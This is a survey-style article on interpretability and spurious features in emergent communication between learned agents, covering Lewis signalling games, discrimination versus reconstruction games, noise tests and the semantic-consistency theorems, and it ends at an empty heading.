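# Interpretability and spurious features in emergent communication between learned agents

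## How agents are trained to invent a code

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which artificial agents, usually neural networks, develop their own signals while learning to solve a task together. The designers supply a task, a channel and a reward for success, but no dictionary or grammar. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) report that interest in the field rose sharply between 2016 and 2018. They count communication between agents and humans among the field's basic goals. However, agents often solve their tasks almost perfectly with codes that people cannot read, and some of those codes represent properties of the data that nobody intended them to represent.

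The sender is the agent that produces a message, and the receiver is the agent that acts on it. Their protocol is the sender's learned mapping from what it sees to messages, together with the receiver's way of acting on those messages.

### One round of the game

Much of this research uses some version of a signalling game. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses a simple version played by two neural networks, a sender and a receiver. A program draws two photographs at random, say a dog and a car, and marks one as the target. The sender gets both, target first, and emits one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one. If it picks the target, both agents receive a reward of 1; otherwise both receive 0. The training procedure then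 adjusts the weights of both networks slightly, and the next round begins.

At the start no symbol means anything. Suppose that in an early round the sender happens to emit symbol 7 for a picture of a car and the receiver happens to point at that picture. Both win, and the update makes the sender slightly more likely to emit 7 for similar pictures and the receiver slightly more likely to point at such pictures when it receives 7. A code forms as many of these chance successes are reinforced.

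The photographs covered 463 everyday concepts, and the agents received them as features from an existing image classifier. After 50,000 training games, every version of the agents succeeded in 99 or 100% of test rounds, including one whose sender used only two symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues interpreted these symbols as a noisy distinction between living and non-living things. In a later experiment, similar agents communicated almost as well about pure visual noise, which cast doubt on that interpretation. Pilot experiments for the same line of work, in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), had already suggested that agents can win the game with a protocol that doesn't match the semantics of natural language.

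### Where the game comes from

The game comes from *Convention* (1969), in which the philosopher David Lewis answered an objection from W. V. Quine. Quine had argued that if conventions are agreements, language cannot be based on them, because people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement. He defined it as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, in a situation where each prefers to conform if the others do. Driving on the right is a convention in this sense, since driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it.

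Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, illustrate signalling with the story of Paul Revere, who must organise the defence against British troops but cannot see how they are coming. A sexton can see, and hangs lanterns in a church tower: one if by land, two if by sea. The reverse code would work equally well, as long as both men used it. Lepore and Stone also point out that the resulting meaning is coarse. One lantern means "the British are coming by land" just as much as it means "prepare the land defences", and nothing in the game favours either reading. Anyone who tries to translate a learned code faces the same ambiguity.

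Lewis assumed that rational people choose their signals. The philosopher Brian Skyrms put evolution and simple learning in place of rational choice, which is what makes the model fit machines. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, works through a game with three states of the world, three signals and three acts, where exactly one act is right in each state. Several stable outcomes exist, and they differ in how much the signals convey:

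| State | Signalling system | Partial pooling | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | signal 3, act 1 (right) | signal 3, act 1 (right) | signal 1, act 3 (wrong) |
| 2 | signal 2, act 2 (right) | signal 1, act 3 (wrong) | signal 1, act 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | signal 1, act 3 (right) | signal 1, act 3 (right) | signal 1, act 3 (right) |

Any reshuffling of the signals in the perfect system gives another perfect system, so there are six, all with the same payoff. In the pooling outcome, the sender uses the same signal in every state, and the receiver always takes the action that suits the most likely state. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Skyrms reports that with two equally likely states, learning leads to a perfect system from almost every starting point, but with three states or unequal odds, some populations get stuck in these poorer outcomes.

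Neural agents can also get stuck on a code that uses one message for several concepts. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, trained agents on 363 concepts with messages of at most two symbols. The agents settled on 31 messages, each covering about eleven concepts, and still picked the right object out of five in 92% of rounds. When allowed longer messages, they used 355 distinct ones and picked the right object in 98.5% of rounds.

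Researchers disagree about how this lineage changed the idea of meaning. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) report in *Models of symbol emergence in communication* that "coordination" occurs 138 times in Lewis's book and "information" 11 times, while in Skyrms's 2010 book on signals they occur 7 and 358 times. They think this shift from coordination to information made it too easy to treat meaning as a mapping from symbols to things. Most experiments on readability do treat it that way, so they test whether messages name objects and properties, when a message might work more like an instruction.

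### Two things a receiver can be asked to do

In a discrimination game, also called a referential game, the receiver must pick the target out of several candidates, the rest of which are distractors. In a reconstruction game, the receiver sees no candidates and must rebuild the sender's input from the message alone.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) formalize both tasks in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. The sender produces a message S(x) for input x. In reconstruction, the receiver R turns the message into a guess at the input, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the input, ‖R(S(x)) − x‖². In discrimination, the receiver assigns a probability to each candidate, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the target. For example, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. Training lowers the average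 loss over many inputs and, in discrimination, over many draws of distractors.

The difference matters because a discrimination message only has to separate the target from the other candidates and can leave out everything else about it. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that perfect play in this game does not guarantee that inputs with the same message have anything in common. The game is still the field's standard setup, and *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses it as about the simplest system in the literature.

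The setup varies a good deal between experiments. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) showed the sender only the target and had the receiver pick it out from among 127 distractors, so a random guess would succeed less than 1% of the time. The sender's messages were strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000.

### Getting a learning signal across the channel

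Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is easy for the receiver, since its output varies smoothly with its weights. The sender, however, has to choose a symbol. A tiny change in its weights usually leaves that choice the same and occasionally switches it to a different symbol, so there is no useful gradient for training the sender.

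REINFORCE, a method from 1992, trains the sender by trial and error. The sender draws a message at random from its current probabilities, and the update makes that message more likely if the round went well and less likely if it went badly. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because the entire message receives a single score. In Havrylov and Titov's setup, there are around 10⁵⁶ possible full-length messages.

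The Gumbel-softmax method makes the choice of symbol smooth during training. The sender passes on a weighted blend of all symbols, with some random noise in the weights, and a temperature setting controls how closely the blend resembles a single symbol. Gradients can flow through the blend, but it carries far more information than a symbol. When Havrylov and Titov switched to real symbols at test time, communication success fell by up to 20%. To fix this, they used the "straight-through" version, which sends a real symbol forward and uses the blend only to compute the gradient backward. That gradient is slightly wrong, but in their checks it almost always pointed in roughly the right direction. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and did better only when messages were one symbol long.

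The choice among these methods does little by itself to determine how readable the code is. They all improve the same score, which includes no term for what a symbol should mean.

### Agents that each see part of a world

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents usually do more than name pictures. They move, search or divide up work, and each sees only part of the situation. Skyrms gives a small example of this partial information, with four states and two senders. One sender can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4} and says "red" or "green". The other can tell whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4} and says "blue" or "yellow". Neither sender knows the exact state, but a receiver who hears both can work it out.

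Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the two designs from 2016 that later work followed. In RIAL, the agents exchange discrete symbols, and each learns from the task reward alone, treating the others as part of its environment. In DIAL, they exchange continuous vectors (lists of real numbers), so the error signal can pass from the receiver back to the sender. The two agents then form one large network, with the message as one of its inner layers. In the work that Lazaridou and Baroni survey, continuous messages reliably improved coordination, while discrete ones gave no consistent gain as environments grew more complex.

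A vector is even harder to interpret than an unknown symbol because there is no finite list of messages to look up. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes learned protocols of this general kind as brittle and hard to debug or trust.

### Spurious features, and two other failures

A spurious feature is a property of the input that helps agents win the training game but that the designers do not want messages to denote. It also may stop helping when the data or partners change. The feature is present in the training data, and an agent that uses it is playing the game well, so whether it counts as spurious depends on what the designers wanted.

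Lazaridou and Baroni give the simplest case, in which two agents must tell apart the photographs in a pair, drawn from about 500 kinds of object. The agents could invent names for the kinds, but they could also compare the average brightness of a patch in the two images, for which two symbols might be enough. The remedy is to design the game so that agents can't win by describing such low-level properties. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues found that the design of the game strongly affects what messages describe. They trained agents on the raw pixels of computer-drawn scenes, each with a single coloured shape. In one version, the beginning and end of a message gave the object's horizontal and vertical position. In another, the sender and receiver saw the target object in different places, so position no longer reliably identified it, and the messages mainly described colour.

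A code can also refer to sensible things and still be unreadable if it is a private convention, in which only the agents that trained together share the mapping from signals to meanings. Lewis's lantern signals, for example, are unreadable to anyone who doesn't know the arrangement. Havrylov and Titov encountered this problem when they made their agents' messages statistically more like English, but the word "red" in such a protocol need not refer to red. Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents that used different codes for the same meaning, depending on their role in the game.

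Harder distractors do not stop agents from settling on a private convention. If both agents swap symbols 3 and 7 in a working protocol, every round has the same outcome and reward as before. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita and colleagues (2022) split the loss of such games into two parts. One measures whether each message identifies a single input, and the other measures whether the receiver interprets messages the way the sender uses them. Neither part depends on how anyone outside the pair uses the symbols. Any link to human words therefore has to come from outside the game, through labels or captions during training or through translation afterwards.

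Some opaque codes are more than a relabelling of a human-designed code, and a classifier can detect this because it can learn any fixed dictionary. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) trained a classifier to guess an agent's situation from its symbols. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 100% for a code that people had designed. If the agents had only shuffled the designers' labels, it would have reached 100% on their code too. The agents had apparently grouped the situations differently or used their symbols inconsistently.

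A receiver may also ignore the messages it gets. For example, a robot may report which of two doors is open to a partner that has learned always to try the left door because it is usually the open one. The reports may be accurate and easy to translate, but translating them doesn't help explain what the partner does. Researchers call it positive signalling when messages depend on what the sender knows, and positive listening when the receiver's behaviour depends on the messages. This example has only positive signalling. In a discrimination game with randomly placed targets, the failure is obvious because success drops to chance. It is harder to notice in a richer world, where agents can collect plenty of reward without communicating. Researchers then have to change the message and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, a clearer vocabulary won't help, but they can reward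 listening or make the task impossible without it.

Researchers who confuse these three problems can easily choose the wrong fix. A perfect translation of the brightness code would read "the target is the brighter one", which is readable but still not about dogs or cars. An agent that no longer relies on brightness may still name dogs and cars with symbols nobody else knows.

### Why anyone needs to read the code

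One reason to make agents' messages interpretable is oversight, because a person who cannot understand them has little to go on when the agents' joint behaviour goes wrong. Another is to help agents work with new partners. From the beginning, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni wanted a language "portable to new situations and to new communication partners", especially humans. Yet most experiments up to 2020 tested agents only with the partners they had trained with, and Lazaridou and Baroni concluded that such tests may measure little more than how well the agents have adapted to each other.

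A high training score does not guarantee success on new data. In experiments by Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, agents succeeded in 98.5% of rounds on familiar concepts, but only 81.6% on unseen concepts of the same sort and 42.6% on invented objects with randomly assigned properties, where chance was 20%. These agents received lists of attributes rather than pixels, so brightness or texture cannot explain the drop. Even so, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) reports that few studies have concentrated on making these languages interpretable.

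## What agents trained only for success communicate about

The first evidence that agents name kinds of object came from the 2016 game, whose 463 concepts fall into 20 broad categories, such as mammals, weapons and vehicles. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then measured purity, the share of concepts that belong to their group's majority category. If one symbol covered six mammals and four vehicles, six of those ten concepts would count towards purity. For one sender with 100 symbols available, purity was 41%, compared with about 18% for symbols assigned at random.

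They also tried to push the agents further towards concepts by showing them different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so the details of a single photograph no longer helped. Purity rose to 45%, but the score expected by chance rose more, to about 24%, so the margin over chance shrank slightly. Lazaridou and colleagues still took their results to suggest that the symbols captured general conceptual properties rather than low-level visual ones.

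Purity depends only on which symbol goes with which picture. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games in *How agents see things*, examined how the agents represented the pictures internally, and came to the opposite conclusion.

### Comparing how two agents see the same pictures

Bouchacourt and Baroni used the same 463 concepts, with 100 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The agents received each photograph only as a list of 4,096 numbers from the second-to-last layer of VGG, an existing image classifier. Layers this close to the classifier's final answer already reflect what kind of object a picture shows. The sender chose one of 100 symbols, although vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols gave the same patterns. They trained agents on each game 100 times, each time from different random starting weights, and counted a run as successful if the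 agents won at least 80% of validation rounds.

Each agent converts VGG's list into an internal vector of its own. Comparing these vectors number by number would be pointless, because the fifth number in the sender's vector has nothing to do with the fifth number in the receiver's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing similarities between pictures:

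1. Give both agents the same set of pictures and record each agent's vector for each picture.
2. For each agent separately, compute how similar its vectors are for every pair of pictures. Bouchacourt and Baroni used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.
3. Rank the pairs by similarity, again separately for each agent, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is the RSA score.

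For example, take two photographs of dogs and one of a car. Suppose the similarity in VGG's features is 0.8 between the two dogs, 0.1 between the first dog and the car, and 0.2 between the second dog and the car. If the sender's similarities for these pairs are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the receiver's are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, the agents rank the pairs identically, so their RSA score with each other is 1. But both agents reverse VGG's ranking, so each has an RSA score of −1 with the input.

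Bouchacourt and Baroni computed the scores on 4,610 new photographs, which make more than ten million pairs. They had expected both agents to stay close to the input, since VGG's similarities already separate the concepts that the agents had to tell apart. The average scores were:

| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
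| Same image, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, successful partners represented the similarities between pictures in almost the same way, but these similarities had little to do with those in the VGG input. The few pairs of agents that failed stayed closer to the input, so Bouchacourt and Baroni suggested that agents have to drift away from it to communicate. The different-image game doesn't support this, because the agents that failed there had drifted at least as far as those that succeeded.

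Bouchacourt and Baroni's results also count against a more innocent explanation of drift, in which agents that only ever have to tell dogs from cars stop distinguishing one dog from another. People are similarly bad at hearing differences between sounds that their language treats as the same. Losing these distinctions would lower the RSA score with the input, but it would also make two pictures of the same concept more alike to the sender, and they were less alike. Pictures of the same concept were 1.94 standard deviations more alike than the average pair in VGG's features, but for the sender the figure was only 0.57 in the same-image game and 1.07 in the different-image game.

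In the most extreme cases, the agents' similarities were far from those in the input. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 for the sender and −0.59 for the receiver. A cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver. On average, though, pictures of the same concept were still more alike than most, even at 0.57. In the different-image game, pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, became somewhat more alike than in the input (0.75 standard deviations above average, up from 0.61), so these agents seem to have kept some information about broad classes.

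### Winning with pure noise

To test whether trained agents relied on what the pictures showed, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the pictures with vectors of random numbers, scaled to the same length as the real inputs. Agents trained on the same-image game won 95% of these rounds, and agents trained on the different-image game won 87%. Guessing would win 50%.

The different-image agents probably did better on noise (87%) than on new photographs in their own game (83%) because the noise test works like the easier same-image game. The sender and receiver must have received the same random vectors, since otherwise their inputs would have been unrelated. When these agents played the same-image game with photographs, they won 98% of rounds.

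Bouchacourt and Baroni also showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, swapping the target the second time. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs. They concluded that the sender compares the two inputs instead of naming a fixed property of the target.

A short calculation supports them. If the sender named the target and ignored the other vector, two random vectors would sometimes get the same name, and swapping them would leave the symbol unchanged. With *k* equally common symbols, this would happen in 1/*k* of pairs, and more often if some symbols were more common than others. So even if the sender used all 100 symbols equally, the symbol should change in at most 99% of pairs. The corresponding sender in the 2016 experiments used only 38 symbols, which would lower the maximum to about 97%. A symbol therefore probably meant something like "the one with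 more of this", and the same input could get different symbols depending on what it was paired with. This is direct evidence only for noise, because Bouchacourt and Baroni did not run the swap on photographs.

### How much follows from the noise result

The agents' success on noise shows that they did not need concepts to win, but they may still have used concepts when the inputs contained them. Bouchacourt and Baroni took the result to suggest that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports.

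Suppose a weighted sum of VGG's 4,096 features is high for animals and low for vehicles. The sender emits symbol 1 if the target has the higher sum of the two images and symbol 2 if it has the lower one. On photographs, this code separates animals from vehicles, and a person could learn to read it. Two random vectors will also differ in this sum by chance, so a receiver that computes it would win on noise too, even though the code is based on a human concept. The purity scores from 2016 would fit a code that is partly like this.

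The noise also entered the game after the VGG stage. These agents never processed pixels, in training or in testing, so the experiment can't show whether they relied on brightness or texture. Bouchacourt and Baroni describe the agents as tuned to "inscrutable low-level relational properties", but the agents compared lists of fairly high-level features. "Inscrutable" and "relational" seem well supported, while "low-level" is a guess. The guess is reasonable for agents that do process pixels. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that such agents can win by sending hash codes, short fingerprints of an image's raw content.

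The evidence is also much weaker for the different-image game, which was meant to encourage agents to communicate about concepts. Only 19 of 100 seeds succeeded, and the noise score comes from the best seed alone. Lazaridou and colleagues had reported 100% success in this game with the same kind of sender, and Bouchacourt and Baroni don't explain the gap. The same-image result is firmer because 96 seeds succeeded, although its noise score also comes from a single seed. That result is enough to show that a near-perfect score on photographs is no evidence that agents are communicating about what the photographs show.

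### The noise test as a routine check

Later researchers used the noise test to check their own agents. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, applied it to agents that learned to see from raw pixels, using images of pure pixel noise. The receiver had to pick the target from among 127 distractors, so random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Agents with separate vision networks succeeded in 43.4% of noise rounds, and agents that shared one network succeeded in 84.7%. When Dessì and colleagues instead trained agents on randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the photographs, success on noise fell to 0.8%, the chance rate they wanted.

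Dessì and colleagues also compared the symbols with ImageNet's category labels and found that agents can succeed on noise and still convey something about categories. They used a score that is 0 if symbols and categories are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The agents with 43.4% success on noise scored 0.50, significantly above chance and not far below the 0.58 of comparable agents that could not communicate about noise at all. On another measure, which gives partial credit when a symbol covers related categories such as cats and dogs, the agents with 43.4% success scored 0.08 and the comparable agents 0.18. For the agents with 84.7% success on noise, neither score differed significantly from chance.

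Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, tested agents on noise. The agents were built around seven existing vision networks and exchanged continuous vectors, and every pair performed at chance. However, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found above-chance success on noise with newer image features.

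Failure on noise doesn't prove that agents use concepts, as Dessì and colleagues acknowledge. The pixel version of the test would miss a simple brightness code. Their noise images had 224 × 224 pixels, and the average of so many random values hardly varies between images. (If single pixels have a standard deviation of 1, that of the averages is about 0.004.) A sender that named images by their overall brightness would therefore give almost all of them the same symbol. Its partner would have to guess, and the agents would appear to have passed the test.

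A finding by Mahaut and colleagues illustrates this limit. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each message as a combination of a few components, and found the pictures that best matched each one. One component seemed to stand for black dogs on white backgrounds. In a collection of scenes that the agents had not trained on, the same component matched mostly dark things against white, such as killer whales or people in black clothing, and none of the matching pictures showed a dog. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that such components may combine simpler properties, including foreground and background colours. The agents can't be relying on colour alone, though, because turning the images grey reduced their success far less than blurring them did.

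### Small changes to the game

Minor details of the game can also decide what agents communicate about. Lazaridou and colleagues ran four versions of their 2018 game with computer-drawn scenes, using agents of the same design in each:

| Game | Candidates | Other changes | Distinct messages | Success on new scenes | What messages described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | none | 1,068 | 93.6% | position |
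| B | 2 | none | 13 | 93.4% | unclear |
| C | 2 | each agent sees the target in a different place | 8 | 85.7% | mainly colour |
| D | 2 | as C, with colours and shapes balanced | 5 | 89.9% | colour |

Games A and B differed only in the number of distractors, and the agents succeeded equally often in both. People could read the code in game A as coordinates, but the 13 messages in game B had no clear relation to anything in the scene. The success rates alone would not reveal this difference. Topographic similarity (TopSim), the correlation between distances among inputs and distances among their messages, fell from 0.13 in game A to 0.006 in game B. The equal success rates are also a little misleading. A random guess succeeds 5% of the time in game A and 50% in game B, so a sender in game B needs to send much less information.

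In games C and D, the agents could have described shape as well as colour, but in game D they used five messages to sort the objects perfectly by colour and ignored shape. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the protocols overfit to the particular game. They note that people who repeatedly describe abstract figures to each other similarly settle on names that suit only that situation.

They also trained simple classifiers to read properties of the scene from the sender's internal representation. In games C and D, the classifiers recovered the object's position 86 to 89% of the time, although position was of little use for communication and the messages mostly described colour. A sender can therefore represent a property without communicating it. Bouchacourt and Baroni's RSA scores compare internal representations, so they can't show by themselves what a symbol conveys.

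### An unreadable code without any pictures

Agents can also invent opaque codes when their inputs contain no low-level features. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent, the answerer, received an object's attributes directly. The other, the questioner, was told which two attributes to report, such as colour and shape. They exchanged two rounds of one-symbol questions and answers, and then the questioner reported the two values. Both agents received a reward of 1 if both values were right and −10 otherwise.

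Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. They tried three versions of the game, and the agents reached 100% on the training objects in all of them.

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for that particular object. For example, a filled red triangle was 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. For new objects, which had no agreed code, the questioner got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time.

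Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough for one word per attribute and one per value, but the agents did not use them that way. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate the whole task, such as X for "style and shape" in either order, and its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answerer then used its two answers together to identify one of 16 combinations of values. The second answer had no meaning apart from the first, and the same symbol could stand for different things in different tasks. The agents' success rate on new objects was 38.5%.

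Finally, they cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. This produced a readable code in which the questioner used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The answer 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%.

None of these codes relied on a spurious visual feature. Even the serial numbers referred to the objects the designers cared about, and a patient observer could have compiled a dictionary of them, although it would have been of little use for new objects. All three codes earned the same reward because they were perfect on the training objects, and the readable one emerged only when vocabulary and memory were limited. Kottur and colleagues could choose those limits because they had built the world and knew that it had three attributes with four values each, but nobody has such a list for photographs.

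## Why task success does not fix what messages mean

Kottur and colleagues' agents earned the same reward with a readable code as with one that amounted to serial numbers. Ben Zion and colleagues explain mathematically how this can happen. They show that, under mild assumptions, every optimal code in the reconstruction game groups similar inputs together, but a code can be optimal in the discrimination game without doing so.

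### Semantic consistency

Agents usually have fewer messages than inputs, so a message has to cover a group of inputs. A person can look through the group and work out what the message means if it consists mostly of dogs, for example, but not if it is arbitrary. Ben Zion and colleagues call a protocol semantically consistent if inputs with the same message are, on average, more alike than inputs drawn at random.

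To make this exact, they treat each input as a list of numbers and use the squared distance between two lists as the measure of how different the inputs are. The variance of the inputs, Var[X], is their average squared distance from their mean. Two inputs drawn at random differ by twice the variance on average, so the definition can be written in terms of variance alone:

Σₘ P(m) · Var[X | m] < Var[X]

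Here P(m) is the share of inputs that get message m, and Var[X | m] is the variance among those inputs. The left side is the variance that remains once the message is known. The gap between the two sides is the variance that the messages explain.

This condition is easy to meet because the left side can never exceed the right, and the two are equal only if the inputs for every message have the same mean. A code that assigns messages to inputs at random will almost always pass, because the group means will differ slightly by chance. A code with a separate message for every input also passes, since no variance remains within a message. A more informative measure is how much variance the messages explain compared with a random code that uses each message equally often.

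### What an optimal sender does in each game

Ben Zion and colleagues first find the best possible receiver for a given sender, then ask which sender does best when paired with its best receiver. They assume the receiver is unrestricted, meaning it can be any function.

In reconstruction, the receiver learns from message m only that the input belongs to the group for m. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of that group, and its expected squared error is the group's variance. Averaged over messages, the loss is Σₘ P(m) · Var[X | m], which is the left side of the definition. (K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into k compact groups, is designed to minimise the same quantity.) So if the sender can produce at least one semantically consistent protocol, every optimal protocol is semantically consistent.

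In discrimination, the best receiver rules out every candidate to which the sender would have given a different message, then divides its probability equally among the rest. With one distractor, there are two possibilities. If the distractor would have got a different message, the receiver is certain of the target and the loss is 0. If it would have got the same message, which happens with probability P(m), the receiver has to guess and the loss is log 2. The average loss is log 2 · Σₘ P(m)². The constant makes no difference to which sender is best, so an optimal sender minimises

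Σₘ P(m)²

With more distractors, the loss is the average of log(1 + the number of distractors that share the target's message). This average also depends only on P(m). Given a fixed set of messages, the sender does best by using them all equally often. Any sender that does so is optimal with the right receiver, however it groups the inputs.

Ben Zion and colleagues conclude that some discrimination games have optimal protocols that are not semantically consistent, even though a consistent protocol is available. One of their examples has six messages and twelve inputs, the whole numbers from −6 to 6 except zero. The sender uses one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on. Each pair has a mean of 0, so the messages explain none of the variance, yet no other code with six messages achieves a lower loss. All 10,395 ways to divide the twelve numbers into pairs are equally good in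 this game.

The theorem shows that the reward does not discourage agents from learning a code like this, but it does not predict that they will learn one. This is compatible with their success on pure noise, which contains no meaningful groups to find.

### Four objects and two messages

A smaller example shows the difference between the games. The sender has two messages for four equally likely objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Each object's first coordinate is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and its second is +1 for circle and −1 for square, so the red circle is (1, 1) and the blue square is (−1, −1). The mean is (0, 0), and every object is at a squared distance of 2 from it, so the total variance is 2.

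| Code | Message 1 | Message 2 | Σ P(m)² | Success with one distractor | Variance within messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | both red objects | both blue objects | 0.5 | 75% | 1 |
| Shape | both circles | both squares | 0.5 | 75% | 1 |
| Opposites | red circle, blue square | red square, blue circle | 0.5 | 75% | 2 |
| Lopsided | red circle | the other three | 0.625 | 69% | 1.33 |

The first three codes are equally good for discrimination, and the receiver wins 75% of rounds with each. In half of the rounds, the distractor has a different message from the target, so the receiver always wins. In the other half, the distractor has the same message as the target (and may be the same object), so the receiver has to guess and wins half the time.

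Reconstruction distinguishes the colour code from the opposites code. The mean of the two red objects is (1, 0), at a squared distance of 1 from each, so the colour code leaves a variance of 1. The mean of the red circle and the blue square is (0, 0), so the opposites code leaves a variance of 2, the same as with no message. Under the opposites code, the receiver's best guess is still the midpoint of all four objects.

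The opposites code is semantically inconsistent, but it does better at discrimination than the lopsided code, which is consistent. So discrimination can favour an inconsistent code that uses its messages more evenly. Neither game gives the agents a reason to prefer colour to shape, so a designer who wants messages about shape has to build that preference into the game or the data.

### Bringing labels into the game

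These results apply to the plain discrimination game, in which the candidates are independent random draws. Ben Zion and colleagues also analyse several common variants.

In global discrimination, the receiver assigns a probability to every possible input instead of to a few candidates. Optimal protocols then maximise the mutual information between inputs and messages, a measure of how much a message narrows down the input. Distances between inputs still play no role, so the groups of inputs that share a message can be arbitrary.

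In supervised discrimination, the distractors never have the same label as the target. With one distractor and equally common labels, the sender minimises Σₘ P(m)² − Σₘ Σᵧ P(m, y)², where P(m, y) is the share of inputs with message m and label y. The second sum is large when each message covers a single label. If colour is the label in the four-object example, this expression equals 0 for the colour code and 0.25 for the shape and opposites codes. Agents win every round with the colour code and 75% of rounds with either of the others. They can play this game perfectly with one message per label, so they have no reason to communicate anything else about the input.

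A related variant removes the target from the candidates, and the receiver has to pick a different input with the same label. Optimal messages in this game carry as much information about the label as possible.

In the reverse of supervised discrimination, all distractors share the target's label. This encourages the sender to use different messages for inputs of the same kind, though it may seem a good way to force agents to communicate more detail. In the four-object example, the colour code would become useless, and the shape and opposites codes would do equally well. Ben Zion and colleagues expect such a game to produce counter-intuitive codes, so harder distractors do not necessarily make messages more meaningful.

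### Swapping the symbols

Even if every message covers a sensible group of inputs, the agents can still swap symbols 3 and 7 without any effect on the reward. The same holds for any reshuffling π of the symbols. If the sender S applies π to each symbol it sends and the receiver R undoes π before it acts, then for every input x the new pair produces

R(π⁻¹(π(S(x)))) = R(S(x))

This relabeling of the symbols leaves the loss, the success rate and the groups of inputs unchanged, so semantic consistency and purity also stay the same. With ten symbols, there are 10! = 3,628,800 versions of one code, and all get identical scores. A score that depends only on the sender and receiver therefore cannot establish that a person would read the symbols as the receiver does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a similar result for learned English explanations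 of a language model's internal activations.

A game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) illustrates the problem this creates for new partners. Two players who cannot talk each pick a lever from the same set, and both earn 1 point if they pick the same one. A pair that practises together can settle on any lever, but two strangers have no way to single one out. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, strangers do better to choose it, because it is the only one that stands out. The symbols in a new signalling game are like the identical levers. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope (2021) reshuffled the symbols at random in every training episode so that agents couldn't rely on a fixed assignment, and the agents communicated better with partners they had never met.

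Two agents can succeed every time without sharing a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), two agents took turns as sender and receiver in a world with two states and two actions. The sender saw the state but not the receiver's action, and neither agent knew in advance which action suited which state. Across 1,000 repetitions, the pairs converged on full reward, but in about 40% of them the sender would always have taken the opposite action to the receiver's if it had received its own signal. These agents had developed two codes, one for each direction. Agent A might use a signal for red while agent B used the same signal for green, and each had learned to respond correctly to the other.

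When a third agent joined pairs trained in this way, the average reward was still only 0.80 out of 1 after another 10,000 episodes. Groups of three agents that all played with each other from the start almost always ended up with a single code, because each agent has only one way of responding to a signal. If C has to understand both A and B, then A and B must send the same signals for the same states, and the same holds for every other pair of senders. A shared code removes the misunderstanding within the group, but it is still a private convention that any outsider has to learn.

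### Topographic similarity

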